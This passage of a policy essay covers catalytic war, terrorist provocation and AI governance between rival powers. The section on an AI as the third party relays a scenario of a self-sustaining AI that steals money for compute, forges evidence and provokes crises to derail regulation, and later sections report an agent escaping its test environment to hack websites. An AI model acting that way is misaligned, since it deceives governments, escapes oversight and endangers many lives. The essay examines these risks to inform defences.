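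If neither denial nor defence is enough, the remaining option is to watch everybody. Bostrom described an extreme version in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He was exploring how society might survive a technology like an easily made nuclear bomb, and he recognised the danger of tyranny. Most people would reasonably refuse such surveillance while the risk of AI-assisted terrorism is as uncertain as it is now. It would also be very useful to any fanatical government that gained control of it, so if society doesn't strengthen its defences in time, people could eventually lose their privacy as well as their safety.

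### A common interest between rivals

Two governments that want to dominate each other can still both want to keep biological weapons from a cult, because an epidemic that started in one country would spread to the other. Unlike an AI slowdown, keeping weapons from terrorists also requires a government to give up little. It can continue its own AI research at full speed, so it has less reason to cheat and less to fear if the other side does.

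There are good precedents for rival governments cooperating against a shared threat. In 2004 the UN Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, voted unanimously to require all countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate controls on exports that could help someone make such weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox. They succeeded even though the Soviet Union, which was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, was not a trustworthy partner in everything.

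Cooperation on chip controls is harder, because the United States uses them to slow China down as well as to keep chips from terrorists. China has little reason to help enforce rules aimed partly at itself. The two governments might do better to start with DNA screening and pre-release tests of open-weight models, which don't obviously favour either side. China would give up more by agreeing to the tests, since its companies lead in open-weight models and gain influence by giving them away. But it also has its own reason to want them, because someone planning an attack in China could download a model released in Beijing as easily as someone planning one in America.

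## Third parties who provoke wars or wreck agreements

A group that cannot build a weapon capable of killing millions might still get a government to use one. Aum Shinrikyo similarly hoped its attacks would set off an apocalyptic war. Threatening such a group with retaliation achieves little, because the group wants retaliation and expects it to fall mainly on other people. But the group succeeds only if it can fool or enrage governments, and rival governments can make themselves harder to fool without knowing who the group is.

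### Catalytic war

Strategists call this kind of conflict a catalytic war, and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn included it in a 1960 list of ways a nuclear war might begin. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) defines it as a war or worsening crisis that a third party deliberately causes between two nuclear-armed states. The third party most writers on the subject had in mind was a smaller nuclear power, or an ally of one of the two states, with something to gain.

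Sometimes the third party wants only a crisis. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, mostly in the 1980s. In an emergency, it planned to reveal or test one in the hope that the United States would step in to protect it. It never used the plan and later dismantled the bombs. A government with such a plan risks nuclear war but has strong reasons to avoid it, unlike a terrorist group that wants the war.

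Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two ways terrorists might try to start a nuclear war. The technical way is to break into a country's nuclear command system and launch its weapons, or to feed its early-warning system false signs of an incoming attack. The political way is to attack a nuclear-armed state and plant evidence that a rival did it (a "false-flag" operation). If the two states were already close to war, a large attack with ordinary explosives might be enough.

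Terrorist attacks have already led nuclear-armed states to fight. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May. The gunmen did not need to plant evidence implicating Pakistan, because India had long accused it of sponsoring such groups. But the fighting ended in a ceasefire, which suggests that provoking a limited conflict between rivals is much easier than provoking a war that destroys them both.

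### An AI system as the third party

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear weapons, argues that the third party could be an AI system acting for itself. He means one that can "economically sustain and extend" its own operation without human involvement, by earning or stealing money to pay for its computing. Such a system would be harder to shut down than one in a known data centre.

Panda suggests several things it could do without touching a nuclear system. It could pay militias to start violence along a disputed border, or forge messages between two governments during a crisis. It could also pose online as a human expert on one country's missiles and build a record of accuracy. In a crisis, it could then publish false evidence that the country had moved warheads out of warehouses to a forward base. The rival's intelligence analysts might believe the evidence because the supposed expert had never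 been wrong.

The AI could have a reason to provoke a crisis without wanting a nuclear war. In another of Panda's examples, two nuclear powers start to regulate the computing that the AI relies on, and a crisis between them would distract them from doing so. An agreement to control AI could therefore give such a system a motive to wreck it.

Panda acknowledges that this is speculative, and nobody has shown that a self-supporting AI of this kind exists. If such an AI wanted more computing power, it would also have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which would destroy chips and power stations. Much like South Africa, it would need a crisis that stayed under control, and it could misjudge the risk as a human taking the same gamble might.

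Recent accidents make parts of the argument easier to believe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron, 2026). OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agent was responsible, according to *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026). Outside researchers later found attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government websites, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026).

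These agents were not paying for their own computing, and there is no sign that any of them was trying to cause a crisis. Australia is also an American ally. If an agent had broken into a Chinese military network instead, China might have traced the attack to an American company, and the American government, knowing nothing about it, could have honestly denied responsibility. Panda similarly argues that a frightened government that detects an AI acting for itself may assume its rival is controlling the AI.

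### Three routes to catastrophe

Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists could bring about human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in several ways, including by provoking a war. They distinguish three pathways. In an existential attack, terrorists do the damage directly, for example with an engineered pathogen, or indirectly, by getting states to do it. An "existential spoiler" sabotages something that protects humanity. Systemic harm is an unintended result of ordinary terrorism, usually because of how governments react.

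| Pathway | Must the group want the catastrophe? | Skill and resources | Dependence on luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Yes | Extremely high | Lower |
| Provoking a nuclear war | Yes | High | High, since leaders must react as planned at a tense moment |
| Spoiler | Usually | Often modest | Very high, since a catastrophe must already be close |
| Systemic harm | No | Can be low | Very high |

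One example of a spoiler is a terrorist group's sympathiser at NASA who sabotages a mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. The group could kill everyone this way without directly attacking anyone, but only if such an asteroid were on its way. Bombing a climate summit would achieve much less, because governments could hold another one a few weeks later.

Terrorism can cause systemic harm through the way governments respond to it. After a biological attack, governments might restrict research so severely that scientists are unprepared for a natural epidemic. A government might also neglect other dangers while it concentrates on terrorism, or it might overreact. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a state that hastily removes the safeguards from a superintelligent AI to hunt down a terrorist group.

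Skill and luck can partly replace each other. An assassin with a pistol could start a war between great powers, as one did in Sarajevo in 1914, but only if many other people reacted in ways that led to war. A group that set off a nuclear weapon would depend less on luck, but a nuclear weapon would be far harder to get than a pistol.

Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the overall likelihood as extremely low because of these demands on skill and luck. They call their comparison of the pathways preliminary, and they can't check it against past cases because a successful attack would leave no one to study it. Their rating also applies only to the end of humanity or civilisation. A provoked war that killed ten million people, or an attack that wrecked an AI treaty, could be a good deal more likely.

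### What AI has changed since 2023

In August 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman warned that AI might lower the barriers considerably. It has probably lowered them more for provocation than for direct attack, which still requires practical laboratory work. A false-flag operation depends largely on forged documents, recordings and computer break-ins, and AI can help with all of these.

AI can also help a small group find a target. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was tracking American naval forces with its Claude models and public information, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The user may have had a government's support, but the information was available to anyone.

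Suppose a false-flag attack leads to nuclear war only if the two states are already in a crisis (a 10 per cent chance), the victim believes the planted evidence (10 per cent), the victim strikes back (30 per cent), and the fighting becomes nuclear (5 per cent). Multiplying these invented figures gives a chance of about 1 in 6,700. If better forgeries raise the chance of belief to 50 per cent, the chance of nuclear war rises to about 1 in 1,300. If the group can also wait for a crisis before it acts, the chance rises to about 1 in 130.

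Better forgery helps the group in this example, but less than patience does. AI doesn't improve the group's chances at the last two steps unless it also rushes leaders' decisions. Governments can also use AI to detect forgeries and trace attackers. The judgement that terrorists are very unlikely to destroy humanity therefore still looks reasonable, although the margin of safety is probably smaller than it was in 2023.

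### The Chinese ship

An AI error can also move two nuclear powers toward a confrontation without any third party. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes such a case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

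According to Schuler, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

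One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and followed it for weeks. China was furious, but there was no fighting. CNN's account also rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship in its story was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment.

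*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the episode deserved more attention than the fear of rogue AI because it happened under direct human supervision. Biddle goes too far in suggesting that it could have led to human extinction, which would have required many more mistakes. But he is right that human supervision offers little protection if the supervisor simply passes on what the AI produces. A provocateur could exploit the same weakness by planting false shipping records online, which might end up in a secret report without anyone breaking into a government system.

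### False blame in AI governance

Kallenborn and Ackerman mention AI only as one of several possible dangers, and Panda mentions AI regulation in a single scenario. The following paragraphs apply their ideas to sabotage threats and AI treaties, which is an extrapolation.

Suppose two states have each threatened to sabotage the other's AI project under MAIM, and an explosion then destroys a data centre in one of them. The other state's threat would make it the obvious suspect, which would give excellent cover to a third party that wanted to start a war.

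As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who carried it out.

But a government that retaliates against an innocent state teaches that state that restraint won't keep it safe. Suppose striking a guilty rival is worth 50, because it discourages more sabotage, while striking an innocent one does 200 worth of harm. The victim should then strike only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of the rival's guilt. A rival's public threats might bring the victim close to that certainty before anyone has examined the wreckage.

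Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness about which acts would bring retaliation. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. Vagueness deters a rival who wants to avoid retaliation, but not a provocateur who wants to cause it. They add that if other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can signal that a rival has gone too far. A third party could forge that signal by carrying out the sabotage.

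Rivals in any race to superintelligence would suspect each other even without MAIM, but MAIM makes sabotage a normal tool of policy, so an attack by a third party is harder to recognise.

A third party could provoke sabotage or end an agreement by forging evidence of a secret AI project. Suppose that 2 per cent of governments in an agreement are running such a project, that a whistleblower leaks documents in 30 per cent of those cases, and that forgers produce equally convincing documents about 1 per cent of the honest governments. After a leak, there is about a 38 per cent chance that the accused government is cheating, which might be enough for others to act. If AI lets forgers target 10 per cent of honest governments, that chance falls to about 6 per cent. Other governments would be right to take leaks less seriously, but they would then be more likely to ignore a real whistleblower, which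 would help governments that are cheating.

A spoiler could attack the agreement itself by killing inspectors or disabling the equipment that monitors chips. He might not want anyone else to die, and might sabotage a halt because he believed that superintelligence would cure every disease. The parties could replace the equipment, but until they did, neither side could see what the other was doing. In the earlier example, a violator with 10,000 hidden chips eventually needed only 26 days to break out, so a month without monitoring would be long enough.

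Lost trust is harder to replace than lost equipment. In early 1996 Hamas, which opposed the peace process between Israel and the Palestinians, killed dozens of Israelis in a series of suicide bombings. That May, Israelis narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the process. The bombings made it harder for Israelis to believe that concessions would bring them safety, though other factors also contributed to the election result and to what followed.

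### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a similar line between the American and Chinese militaries, reserved for AI incidents. Either government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

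A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. When the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen cite, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. Both governments would therefore need to let duty officers say that they don't yet know what happened.

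The officer who answers also needs accurate information. In the first week after the Hugging Face attack, an American official would have had nothing useful to report, because OpenAI itself did not know. Anyone can claim that an attack was an accident, and a leader who had ordered one would do so too. A hotline mainly helps two governments that want to avoid a war and are willing to believe each other for a few hours.

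According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

### Time to decide

Waiting is often the safest response to an unexplained attack. Leaders who suspect a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, because they fear losing the weapons they would use. Losing a data centre does not normally threaten those weapons, so a government can usually take weeks to find out who was responsible. Backup copies and spare computing power make waiting easier because the project can continue elsewhere.

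Automated systems could remove that time. Jiang describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the same phrase for very different degrees of automation.

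Each government could adopt these rules on its own, but it will hesitate if it thinks a faster rival would gain an advantage. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which gives the two governments one principle to build on. Neither has publicly endorsed the newer proposals.

### Joint investigation

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to investigate. The Yinhe dispute ended when China let Saudi officials search the ship with American advisers present, and they found none of the chemicals. An attack on an AI project would be harder to investigate jointly, because the evidence would include computer records that reveal how the victim trains its models. The accused government would also have to open some of its own systems, which might contain evidence of other spying. A neutral laboratory could examine the records and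 release only its conclusions, but both sides would have to trust it and agree to use it before a crisis.

Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that states, even adversaries, have a moral obligation to help one another against groups that threaten all of humanity. They expect that in practice states would share only intelligence about specific threats. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists planned to attack large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts. Putin dismissed such warnings as an attempt to intimidate Russians. Days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. Islamic State claimed responsibility, but Russian officials blamed Ukraine.

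The United States was willing to share intelligence with a hostile government, but Russia did not trust it. The episode also shows that a government may prefer to blame its enemy, which limits what any investigation can achieve. A joint investigation can prevent an honest mistake, but it can't restrain a leader who wants an excuse for war.

### Screening insiders

A small group's best chance of acquiring great power may be through a sympathiser in the right job. An insider could connect an isolated nuclear network to the outside world, falsify the readings from a monitored data centre or remove the safeguards from a powerful model. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that organisations protecting humanity from catastrophe should screen their staff for signs of extreme misanthropy. Such screening would wrongly flag many harmless pessimists. Requiring two people to approve any dangerous action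 is fairer and probably more reliable, because a lone insider would need an accomplice.

Screening requires less cooperation between rivals than the other remedies, because each government can check its own staff without anyone's permission. But each also depends on the other's checks, since a saboteur in a Chinese laboratory could start a crisis that kills Americans. Screening international inspectors requires particular care. Each side will want to vet the other's nationals before letting them near its chips, but a government could obstruct inspections by rejecting one inspector after another.
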